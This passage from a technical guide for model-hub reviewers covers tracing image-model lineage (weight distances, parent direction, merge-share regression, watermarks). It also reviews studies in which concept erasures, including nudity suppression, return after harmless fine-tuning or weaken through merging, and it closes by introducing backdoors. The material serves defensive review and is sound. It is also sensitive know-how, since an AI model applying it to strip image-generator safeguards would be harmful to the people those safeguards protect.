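Neither measure works on an adapter that comes as a separate file, because the file has no base weights to compare. The shapes of the adapter's matrices narrow the possible bases to one architecture family, such as Stable Diffusion 1 or FLUX.1, but every fine-tuned version and merge in that family has the same shapes. Because most new image derivatives are adapters, a reviewer will often have to rely on the declared base and whatever the training software wrote into the file.

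A reviewer also can't tell an original from an exact copy by comparing weights, since the distance between them is zero. That requires upload dates or the hubs' own records.

### Telling parent from child

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it shows that they are related but not which came first. Upload dates are the simplest clue. In the more than 400,000 documented relationships that Horwitz and colleagues checked for the Atlas, the parent had the earlier date 99.73% of the time. Dates fail when someone re-uploads a deleted model. The archival copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has a later upload date than thousands of its descendants.

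The weights contain some evidence of direction too. The 2024 paper uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight in a layer, μ is the layer's average weight and E is the average over the layer. The method sums k over the layers. The researchers found that k tends to rise while a model trains on broad data and fall while it trains on a narrow task. In an ordinary fine-tuned family, the model with the highest total is therefore probably the parent.

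To use this test, a reviewer must know which type of training took place. Horwitz and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, where later versions came from more training on general data, so they reversed the rule. They recovered the published family tree except for one link, placing version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two are siblings. The distance measurement caused this error, while the direction was correct.

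*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family, called a witness. Different fine-tuning runs from one parent tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so the children lie in different directions when viewed from the parent. Viewed from one child, the parent and the other children lie in roughly the same direction, because the path to a sibling includes undoing the child's own changes.

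Two numbers are enough to show the effect. Suppose a base has only two weights, and describe each derivative by how far it has moved from the base. One fine-tuned model has changed by (2, 0) and another by (0, 4). Seen from the base, these directions are at right angles, and their cosine similarity is 0. Seen from the first fine-tuned model, the base is in direction (−2, 0) and the second model is in direction (−2, 4). Their cosine similarity is

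4 / (2 × √20) ≈ 0.45

The score is lower when measured from the base, so the base is the parent. The reviewer does not need to know the training data or the dates.

A known weakness of the rule is that it can fail if the first child has barely changed from its parent or if the two makers trained on similar material. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between the two children's changes, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the second's. The rule correctly identifies the first child's parent when ρ < λ/2. In the example, ρ is 0 and λ is 0.5, so the condition holds. Averaging over several witnesses reduces the errors.

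Li and colleagues tested the method on five families of image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each with one base and four fine-tuned descendants. With one witness, it picked the correct parent in up to 90% of cases, compared with 70% for kurtosis and 50% for a rule based on the overall size of the weights. It also found the base in four of the five families. It was less reliable at telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with about 80% accuracy after adjusting for the number of pairs of each type.

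These results cover only five families and were scored against declared metadata, which may be wrong. A reviewer also has to know beforehand that the models belong to one family. But the method does not require running the models, so a reviewer can use it without writing prompts or generating images.

### Recovering the shares in a merge

For a merge, the reviewer wants to know the parent models and their proportions, because a safeguard from a parent with a 10% share is less likely to survive than one from a parent with a 90% share. These shares are simple to calculate when the merge is a weighted average.

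Take the same two fine-tuned models, with changes of (2, 0) and (0, 4), and suppose that someone has merged them. The merged model's change from the base is (1.2, 1.6). The unknown shares a and b must satisfy

a(2, 0) + b(0, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)

The first weight gives 2a = 1.2, so a = 0.6. The second gives 4b = 1.6, so b = 0.4. The shares add up to 1, so the merge is 60% of the first model and 40% of the second, with nothing left for the base itself.

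A real model has billions of weights and no exact solution, so Bin Adil and Aamir use regression, which finds the shares that leave the smallest total squared error:

y − x₀ ≈ Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

Here y is a sample of weights from the merged model, x₀ is the same sample from the base, and each xᵢ is the sample from a possible parent. The base's share is 1 minus the sum of the aᵢ.

Subtracting the base is essential. If the base's two weights in the example are (100, 100), the parents are (102, 100) and (100, 104), which point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9996. A regression on such similar numbers is very sensitive to noise. After the subtraction, the parents' changes are at right angles and easy to separate. Real fine-tuned models also have nearly identical weights but mostly unrelated changes.

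A regression can only divide the merge among the candidates the reviewer supplies. If the second parent is missing from the list in the example, the best fit is 0.6 for the first parent and 0.4 for the base, which looks like a weaker version of the first model. The warning sign is the leftover change of (0, 1.6), which is 80% as large as the merged model's whole change. Similarly, when Bin Adil and Aamir left out a real model's true parent, the regression gave a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. Their tool therefore reports a merge only if the mixture's error is at least 30% lower than the best single candidate's. Even an irrelevant second parent lowers the error by about 25% by chance.

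The method was tested on merges with published recipes. In one, the maker combined three language models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the regression estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result "ambiguous" because two of the parents were very similar and the maker's merging method added noise. In another merge, the shares varied from layer to layer, and the estimates correlated with the published values at 0.999 for the attention layers and 0.970 for the other main group.

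All the evidence on recovering shares comes from language models. The mathematics only requires the merge to be roughly a weighted average, and image models are still usually merged by plain averaging, so the method should work at least as well on them. This is an inference that someone should test on image merges with known recipes. Li and colleagues' method does not provide the missing evidence, because it can place a merge below the family's base but does not identify the models that went into it.

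Assembling the list of candidate parents may be harder than running the regression. A popular image base model has thousands of descendants, and some are no longer online. In the Alder example, a reviewer could still detect the watercolour model's share of the hobbyist's merge and a large unexplained remainder, but could not confirm that the deleted architectural model was the other parent unless someone had kept a copy.

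### How far to trust the tools

The Atlas researchers combined weight distances with upload dates and rules about how people publish models. One rule distinguishes checkpoints that a maker saved during a single training run from models that the maker trained separately from one parent. Checkpoints that are close in time also have similar weights, which is less true of models from separate runs. Without this rule, accuracy on the descendants of Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 85% to 72%. Assigning every model to the most common parent would have been right 37% of the time.

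The *modelDNA* tool is meant to check one model at a time. It downloads 100 to 300 MB of a typical language model instead of the full 15 GB, compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models, and estimates the probability that the model descends from one of them. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error, so the tool reports descent only when the probability is at least 90% and calls anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive. In their benchmark, it chose the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in the scored test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models.

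These results are excellent, but the test was small. With 13 successes out of 13, the true success rate could be as low as about 79% at 95% confidence, and the true rate of false matches could be almost 3%. The tool also has trouble distinguishing versions of the same base, because it declares a tie when a model matches two closely related releases about equally well. This distinction is often the most important one for safeguards, since Alder 1.1 has concept erasure and Alder 1.0 does not. A reviewer with both versions could compare the derivative with each of them in only the layers that the erasure changed, but none of these papers tests that approach.

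Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, examine the models' behavior as well as their weights. They construct a third model from the difference between the suspected parent and child, run all three on the same images, and check whether the child's internal responses and the third model's responses together match the parent's. A network trained on known pairs turns the match into a score. Across several types of model, parents and children generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated models below 0.2. The gap was narrower in a diffusion family, where grandparents scored about 0.4 and unrelated models about 0.2.

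The method requires the parent model's weights from before its training began and sample images from its training data. Usually only the developer has these, so the method suits a formal dispute in which a developer submits evidence to a neutral examiner. It is of little use to a hub moderator with a queue of uploads.

The table compares the results for the other methods.

| Method | Task | Image generators | Other models |
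|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2024 | Rebuild a family tree | All but one link among Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 | 83 to 100% of links, image classifiers |
| Horwitz and colleagues, 2025 | Find each model's parent | 85%, Stable Diffusion 2 | 79% and 80%, two language families |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Tell parent from child | 85 or 90%, depending on the measure | 94 or 95%, language models |
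| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Find a family's base | 4 of 5 families | 15 or 16 of 16 language families |
| Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026 | Choose a parent from eight candidates | Not tested | 13 of 13, language models |
| Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026 | Recover the shares in a merge | Not tested | Within 0.011 for one three-parent merge, language models |

An accuracy of 85 or 90% is enough to decide which models to test first, but not enough to justify a public accusation or the removal of a model without other evidence. The tests also mostly involve people who were not trying to hide anything. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that someone who deliberately rearranges or retrains a model can defeat some or all of their signals. Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which a maker trains a new model on another model's outputs without copying its weights.

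A reviewer should record how each link in the lineage was established. A link is "declared" if only the uploader's statement supports it, and "declared, weights consistent" if a comparison of the weights agrees with that statement. It is "inferred" if the weights suggest a parent that the uploader did not name, in which case the entry should ideally include the tool used and its score. A link without good evidence is "unknown", and the reviewer should not assume that the derivative inherited any safeguard from the base.

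### Watermarks in the images

A developer can also build a watermark into the images a model makes. One way is to train the image decoder so that every image it produces contains an invisible pattern that encodes a fixed string of bits. A separate detector reads the bits from an image and compares them with the developer's string.

A match is strong evidence if the string is long enough. If the detector reads random bits from an unmarked image, its chance of matching all of a 32-bit string is 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Cropping and compression can corrupt some bits, so a developer may accept up to four errors, which raises the chance of a false match to about 1 in 104,000. That is still low for one image, but a hub that scanned millions of images would get some false matches.

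Unlike comparing weights, checking the watermark requires only the images, which helps when someone offers a derivative through a website without sharing the file. If the developer uses a different string for each release, the watermark could also distinguish Alder 1.0 from Alder 1.1. However, it identifies only the marked release, not any later fine-tuning, adapters or merges. A watermark added after generation by separate software is weaker evidence because it shows which software someone used, not where the weights came from.

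Watermarks that depend on a model's weights may be lost when the model is later changed. Shang and colleagues describe identifiers embedded in weights as vulnerable to pruning and fine-tuning. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a derivative came from a different model.

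## Judging what further training does to erased concepts

When a model's lineage shows further training after its developer erased a concept, a reviewer needs to know whether the erasure still works. The reviewer should find out which erasure method the developer used, because further training on 250 harmless pictures has almost completely undone one method's erasure and left another's nearly intact.

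Two methods from 2023, ESD and UCE, represent the main approaches to erasing concepts, and researchers still build on both. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes ESD's training objective as a central component of many later methods and mentions a newer method that refines UCE.

### How ESD trains a model away from a concept

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, requires only the name of a concept and no new images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, designed it to make an image x less likely the more clearly it shows the concept c:

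P_θ(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

Here P₀(x) is the probability that the original model produces the image x, P₀(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and P_θ(x) is the probability of x under the new weights θ. The number η sets the strength of the erasure, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose η is 1 and the original model is equally likely to produce two images, one with a 90% probability of showing a garbage truck and one with a 1% probability. After a perfect erasure of garbage trucks, the first image would be 90 times less likely than the second.

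A diffusion model predicts noise, so the developer has to turn this goal into a target for the noise prediction:

ε̂_θ(zₜ, t, c) ← ε̂₀(zₜ, t) − η[ε̂₀(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t)]

As in the ordinary training loss, zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, but c now stands for the text vectors of the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model makes the prediction ε̂₀, and the copy the developer is training makes the prediction ε̂_θ. The terms without c are predictions for an empty prompt. The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side.

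The term in brackets is how much the concept's name changes the prediction. Image software normally amplifies this change to make a picture fit its prompt, whereas ESD subtracts it. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for "garbage truck", the name adds 0.3. With η at 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After 1,000 small updates towards such targets, the name steers the picture away from garbage trucks.

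The developer also chooses which weights to train. ESD-x changes only the denoising network's cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits erasing concepts that people request by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the network's other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt does not mention it.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes concepts "permanently" and that even someone with the weights could not circumvent it. Experiments with further training have since contradicted this.

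### How UCE rewrites the attention weights

UCE, or unified concept editing, requires no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the matrices that turn text vectors into the keys and values of the cross-attention layers. For each matrix, they look for new weights W that minimise

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase, with text vectors cᵢ, and P is the set to preserve, with text vectors cⱼ. W₀ is the original matrix. The target vᵢ* is the original matrix's output for a harmless replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The first sum makes each erased concept act like its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were.

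A formula gives the best W in one calculation:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

In a small example, let "garbage truck" have the text vector (1, 0), "bus" (0, 1) and "vehicle" (0.5, 0.5), and let W₀ be the single row (3, 5). The original outputs are then 3 for the truck, 5 for the bus and 4 for the vehicle. To replace trucks with vehicles while preserving buses, the formula gives W = (4, 5). This changes the truck's output to 4 and keeps the bus's at 5, but it also changes the vehicle's output from 4 to 4.5, because "vehicle" was not on the list of concepts to preserve.

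UCE works well for erasing things with clear names. Across ten object types, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the images, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u and 78.2% for the original model. UCE reduced nudity by 49%, less than the 64% for ESD-u. UCE edits the model's response to particular words, and many prompts can produce nudity without using the word.

A third method, MACE, combines the two approaches. It trains a LoRA adapter for each concept and then uses a formula to fuse the adapters into the model, which lets a developer erase up to 100 concepts at once (*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, 2026).

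### The concept resurgence experiments

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether erased concepts come back when someone trains the model on other things. It applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE and MACE; SDD and EraseDiff, which retrain the model in ways similar to ESD; and SalUn and SHS, which find the weights most closely connected with a concept and then retrain those.

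They set four tasks, each with its own automatic judge:

| Task | What they erased | What they trained on afterwards | How they scored the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 100 people | 25 images each of ten other celebrities | A celebrity recognition model |
| Copyright | Iron Man | Images of nine other characters | A multimodal language model |
| Objects | Cars, ships and birds | Five images each of other things, such as trout and roses | CLIP |
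| Unsafe content | Hate, self-harm, violence and harassment | Images from prompts labelled harmless | A classifier of inappropriate images |

The later training lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA, except after erasure with UCE, when the researchers updated all the weights. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how often the erased concept appeared before and after that training.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
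|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | Not scored |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
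| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

SDD has no score for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to produce usable images of anything.

The results are clearest for celebrities. The recognition model identified the erased person in 14% of the images after ESD, and in 95% after the image model was trained further on ten other celebrities. MACE lost a good part of its effect, while UCE lost almost none, even though its model had the more thorough kind of training.

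UCE's stable score on unsafe content is much less reassuring. About 65% of its images (a score of 0.649) were unsafe before the further training, so there was little erasure left to lose. That is only slightly below the rate expected from the prompts, which the researchers had chosen because the dataset's labels said they gave an inappropriate image at least 70% of the time. SalUn has the same problem on unsafe content and objects, where it scored above 0.8 from the start. A small rise in score is evidence of durable erasure only if the initial score was low.

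Suriyakumar and colleagues describe modest resurgence for MACE on all four tasks, but its object score fell slightly. The Iron Man results are less certain than the others because they come from only five prompts. The "unsafe" task did not include sexual images, though its name makes it sound like the most important task for a hub moderator.

The researchers repeated part of the work on Stable Diffusion 2.1, testing ESD, SDD and UCE but leaving out the object task. ESD again failed on celebrities (0.291 to 0.929), while UCE again kept them erased (0.002 to 0.004). On unsafe content, ESD started from a much better score than in the original tests, 0.155, but still rose to 0.780. UCE went from 0.652 to 0.715. Iron Man did not return after ESD or UCE, but reached 0.167 after SDD. The main contrast between ESD and UCE therefore holds on more than one version of the base model.

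### What affected the size of the return

Very little further training was enough to bring back erased concepts. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the amount of training only for MACE, on a task with ten erased celebrities. Resurgence was 16% with 50 images and the full 1,000 steps, and 12% with 250 images and only 20 steps. It increased with both more images and more steps. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a derivative is safe because its maker used a small dataset, although these figures don't cover the other six methods.

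The number of erased concepts mattered only for ESD, which became much more fragile as the researchers erased more celebrities or objects. Its score of 0.950 comes from the hardest version of the task, erasing 100 people at once.

The researchers suspect that UCE lasts because it maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a person", and changes only the cross-attention layers. They found no resurgence when they trained a UCE-edited model with LoRA, and at most 0.4% recognition when they trained either its cross-attention layers or all its weights. But ESD also mostly changed the cross-attention layers in these experiments and still failed, so how a method changes those layers must matter too.

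Erased objects sometimes came back when nobody had asked for them. In one case, the researchers erased cars with MACE, trained the model on other objects, and asked for an airplane. The picture contained a car. They counted such images over 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep:

| Method | Three objects erased | Five objects erased |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.45% | 0.77% |
| MACE | 0.30% | 0.40% |
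| UCE | 0.37% | 0.03% |
| ESD | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All the rates are below 1%, and the highest comes to about 15 images. Some of these may be ordinary scenes, since an unedited model might also put a car beside an airplane. But a company that relies on blocking the erased concept's name in prompts would miss all of them. Even a low rate matters for a service that makes millions of images.

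### A linear model of concept resurgence

To explain why unrelated training can restore a concept, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model in which one matrix W replaces the entire denoising network. They mix a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

The number αₜ is close to 1 when the image has little noise and close to 0 when it is nearly all noise. The model predicts the noise as Wxₜ, and training reduces the average of ‖Wxₜ − ε‖².

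In this model, an erased concept is a set of directions, C, in the space of images. The researchers assume perfect erasure, so W produces no output in those directions. They write this as P_C W = 0, where P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies in C.

Further training changes W in directions that depend on the new images. Call this second set of directions S. If S and C are at right angles, a change along S has no component in C. If they overlap even slightly, part of each change falls in C, where the erasure had left nothing. Exact right angles are unlikely between a concept and a set of new pictures, so the researchers expect some overlap nearly always. Their first result is a lower limit on how strongly training then pushes the weights in the erased directions:

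‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − αₜ) √γ

The gradient ∇L describes how a small change in each weight would affect the training error, and γ measures the overlap. When the new training has only one direction, γ is the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and C. With a cosine of 0.1 and αₜ at 0.75, the limit is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, and it doubles if the cosine doubles.

The second result concerns how far the weights move in response. Apart from a constant factor, the limit on the best single step is

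√(1 − αₜ) √γ / (αₜλ + 1 − αₜ)

where λ is the largest variance of the new images along any direction in C. With αₜ at 0.75, the denominator is 1 when λ is 1 and 0.28 when λ is 0.04. The same push then moves the weights about 3.6 times as far. A small overlap can therefore cause a large change if the new images hardly vary in the erased directions.

These results can guarantee little when the new training has several directions, because γ is the smallest overlap between any of them and C. If even one direction is at right angles to C, both γ and the limit are zero, however strongly the other directions overlap with C.

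The results are also about weights, and a change in the weights does not necessarily make the model generate the erased concept again. If the new images never vary along an erased direction, the weights can still move a long way, but the model learns to remove everything in that direction as noise. The erased concept would still not appear. For it to return, the new images have to vary somewhat in the erased direction, as pictures of one person's face might when the erased concept is another person's face.

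The linear model has no text prompt either, so it can't explain why typing a celebrity's name produces the right face again. And because it starts from perfect erasure, it makes no distinction between ESD and UCE, although the experiments found a large difference between them. The researchers say they don't know whether the results extend to nonlinear models. The overlap argument is a plausible reason to worry more about training on similar subjects, but a reviewer can't use it to calculate the risk for a real derivative.

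### Training on less similar subjects

The MIT study doesn't show what happens when the new subject is unrelated to the erased one, because other celebrities are fairly close to an erased celebrity. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained the model on four photographs of a dog for 200 steps. They used three common techniques: LoRA; DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few pictures; and Custom Diffusion, which links new words to new subjects by changing only part of the network.

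| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

After fine-tuning on photographs of a dog, models that had guns erased generated some again. The increase was much smaller than for celebrities, which fits the overlap argument, but the difference could equally reflect the shorter training, the smaller number of pictures or the single erased concept. UCE's erasure held up better than ESD's after DreamBooth, but the two were similar after the other two techniques. The scores change in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test images, so a rise from 0.08 to 0.10 may reflect just one more image containing a gun.

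Li, Xiong and colleagues also propose an explanation that concerns the real network rather than the linear model. A cross-attention layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that each compare the text with the image. The researchers found that some heads give nearly the same output before and after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained an erased model further, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's outputs than those of other heads did. Further training would therefore tend to reverse an erasure that relies on changing the stable heads.

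Their own test gives this idea mixed support. When their erasure method could change every head, the gun score rose from 0.00 to 0.34 after DreamBooth. When they protected the 30 most stable heads from the erasure, it rose only to 0.06. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, gave a final score of 0.04. Protecting the stable heads had a clear advantage only against prompts designed to get around the erasure. Limiting how many heads the erasure changes seems to help, but there is weaker evidence that the choice of heads matters.

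### Longer training on a series of subjects

Popular models often go through several rounds of training. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, came closer to this by taking versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a concept erased and training them on ten harmless concepts in turn. When the erased concept was a golf ball, the ten ranged from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. The model saw 50 images of each concept eight times, or 4,000 image presentations in all. Pictures of golf clubs can include a golf ball, so the researchers used a classifier to remove any training image that showed the erased concept.

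Their supplement also gives the original model's score, which makes it possible to see how much of the lost ability came back:

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.11 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.18 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.05 |
| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| A film actor | 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.24 |
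| Van Gogh's style | 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.44 | Not tested | 0.31 → 0.53 |
| Nudity | 0.95 | 0.24 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.70 | Not tested |

As in the MIT study, ESD fails most, MACE comes second and UCE lasts best on objects. But UCE looks less secure here. The score for the actor's face rose from 0.04 to 0.24, about a third of the way back to the original model's score, whereas celebrities barely returned after UCE in the MIT study. The longer training is a likely reason, but the two teams also erased different numbers of people and may have used different classifiers.

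UCE did not erase artistic styles well even before further training. It left Van Gogh's style at 0.31 and Picasso's at 0.51, and further training raised these to 0.53 and 0.70. As with unsafe content, a developer could describe both styles as "erased with UCE" and be right about the method, even though the model still produced them regularly.

The nudity results matter most for sexual abuse, and they are bad for both methods tested. MACE's score rose from 0.16 to 0.68 after only four of the ten concepts. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still classifies MACE as resistant on nudity, because it counts a model as "revived" only if its images also match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did. MACE's images never met that requirement. The requirement makes sense for an object such as a golf ball, but an image can contain nudity without matching the rest of its prompt. The classifier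 may also have made mistakes on poor images. A moderator should check both the classifier's score and some of the images before accepting the "resistant" label.

It is unclear which of the ten concepts did the most to restore the erased one. The supplement describes their order as starting with the most similar concept in one place and the least similar in another, so the scores after four and seven concepts don't show whether similar concepts restore the erased one faster.

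### Suppression and deletion

An erased concept can come back so easily because most erasure methods leave much of what the model knows about it in place. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of erasure. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes much less likely to produce the concept by any route.

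In tests on ten objects and three artistic styles, ESD and UCE both left traces of the erased concept. The methods that came closest to deletion did more damage to other concepts. After one of them, which trains the model directly to make the erased concept improbable, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% of the images, compared with 75% after UCE. Some methods looked like deletion in one test and avoidance in another, so the two categories are better understood as the ends of a range.

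Research on models that end in a classifier provides similar evidence. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* examines what remains inside these models after such edits and attributes much of the apparent success to a mismatch between a model's internal features and the final classifier that takes them as input. Image generators don't end in a classifier, but the finding supports the general concern that a model's output can change while little changes inside it.

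The comparison between ESD and UCE suggests that a deeper erasure does not necessarily last longer. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measures the barrier that an erasure puts between a model and a concept. ESD's average barrier was 257.6 and UCE's was 145.9, while a method that only steers the model during generation scored 4.2. By this measure ESD removes more of the concept, yet ordinary training undoes it much more easily. One possible reason is that UCE replaces the meaning of a name outright, and later training on other subjects is unlikely to restore it. ESD's effect comes from many small adjustments that new training can disturb. No experiment here has tested this explanation.

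UCE's good results show that training a model on other things is unlikely to restore a named object by accident, but the model may still be able to draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that deliberate attempts to recover concepts erased with ESD or UCE can often succeed.

### Applying the evidence to a derivative

For each erased concept, the reviewer should add four details to the base model's record: the erasure method, the score immediately after erasure, the original model's score, and any later training in the lineage. The score immediately after erasure shows whether the safeguard worked before any further training. A developer that reports only "we applied concept erasure" has given none of the information needed to judge how well the erasure will last.

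In the Alder example, suppose the company used ESD to suppress nudity. Training on the illustrator's harmless watercolours probably weakened that erasure, even if they are landscapes, which have little in common with nudity. ESD and MACE both lost most of their effect on nudity after harmless training, and four dog photographs were enough to weaken an erasure of guns. The reviewer should record the erasure as "inherited, probably weakened" until someone tests the derivative. If the company had used UCE to erase a single cartoon character, "inherited, probably intact" would be reasonable after one short round of training, but less reasonable after ten.

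These are starting assumptions for deciding what to test first. All the experiments with further training used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which are several generations old, and most erased celebrities, objects or styles. None tested the safety fine-tuning in FLUX.2, so a reviewer of a FLUX.2 derivative has no comparable figures and needs to compare the derivative's images with the base model's. Alam and colleagues' SPQR benchmark standardises this kind of comparison.

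## Judging what merging and stacking adapters do

Merging weakens an erasure by averaging the edited weights with weights that lack the edit. The experiments on concept resurgence don't cover this, because they involve further training and merging involves none. The fraction of the edit that remains after a merge is easy to calculate, but finding out how much of the protection remains requires tests, and researchers have run few of them on image models.

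### How a merge dilutes an erasure

Let W₀ be the base model's weights before the erasure and E the change that the erasure made, so the erased model is W₀ + E. Someone else fine-tunes the original base and gets W₀ + D. A merge that gives this second model a share a has the weights

(1 − a)(W₀ + E) + a(W₀ + D) = W₀ + (1 − a)E + aD

The merge keeps all of W₀, because both parents contain it, but only a fraction 1 − a of the erasure. An even merge keeps half of the erasure, and merging the result evenly with another unedited model leaves a quarter.

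Suppose one weight is 0.30 in the base model. Erasure lowered it to 0.10 in one copy, and another maker's fine-tuning raised it to 0.34 in a second copy. Merging the two evenly gives 0.22, which halves the erasure's contribution from −0.20 to −0.10. Merging the result evenly with a model whose weight is still 0.30 gives 0.26 and reduces the contribution to −0.05.

There is no dilution if both parents descend from the erased model. Their weights are then W₀ + E + D₁ and W₀ + E + D₂, and the merge is

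W₀ + E + (1 − a)D₁ + aD₂

which contains the whole edit, although D₁ or D₂ may include changes that work against it. In the Alder example, the hobbyist's merge keeps half of the erasure because the architectural model came from Alder 1.0. If it had come from Alder 1.1, the merge would have kept all of it.

The same algebra applies to data filtering. Filtering the base model's training data leaves a gap in what the model learned. That gap is part of W₀, so merging two derivatives of the model doesn't by itself fill it. But if the maker of one derivative trained it on the kind of images the filter removed, the merge receives a share of that training. The average doesn't include the safety checker, which is separate from the merged weights.

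### Why behaviour doesn't follow the share

In a single linear layer, applying half of an edit has half the effect. The UCE edit in the earlier example changed the layer's output for "garbage truck" from 3 to 4, so half of that edit would give 3.5. But an image model also contains many nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in cross-attention.

If the erased word in a two-word prompt scores 3 points higher than the other word, softmax gives it 95% of the attention. If the full edit lowers its score by 6 points, its share falls to 5%. With half the edit its share is 50%, and with a quarter it is still 82%. A quarter of the edit therefore achieves only about 15% of the full effect. This is one of the many calculations that go into a picture.

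Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, blended a whole model with a copy edited to erase a concept. They varied the proportions, which is the merge formula with D equal to zero. For many concepts, the pictures looked the same as the original model's over a wide range of blends, until the edited model's share passed a threshold and the concept abruptly disappeared. A classifier recognised the concept in nearly 100% of the images across most of the range and in 0% beyond the threshold.

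A merge that keeps half the edit may therefore keep all of the erasure or none of it, depending on the concept's threshold. If the threshold were 70%, an even merge would bring the concept back completely, and if it were 40%, the erasure would work as well as before. A complete return seems more likely for the concepts in this study, since the classifier still recognised them across most of the range. Thresholds also differed between concepts, so one merge could preserve one erasure and lose another. The study's main benchmark covers art styles and everyday objects, and the second parent was the untouched original, so any threshold for nudity in a merge of two community models would be a guess.

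The margin also depends on how strong the developer made the edit. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) erase a concept by subtracting a scaled weight change from the model. They warn that the edit can harm the model's other abilities when the developer doesn't know what scale is needed. A merge that halves such an edit is the same as halving its scale. A developer who protected image quality by choosing the weakest edit that passed its tests has probably left little margin for merging, though nobody seems to have tested this.

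### What merging experiments have measured

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that merges an erased image model with an ordinary fine-tuned one, as the hobbyist did, and compares the output before and after. The closest evidence is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

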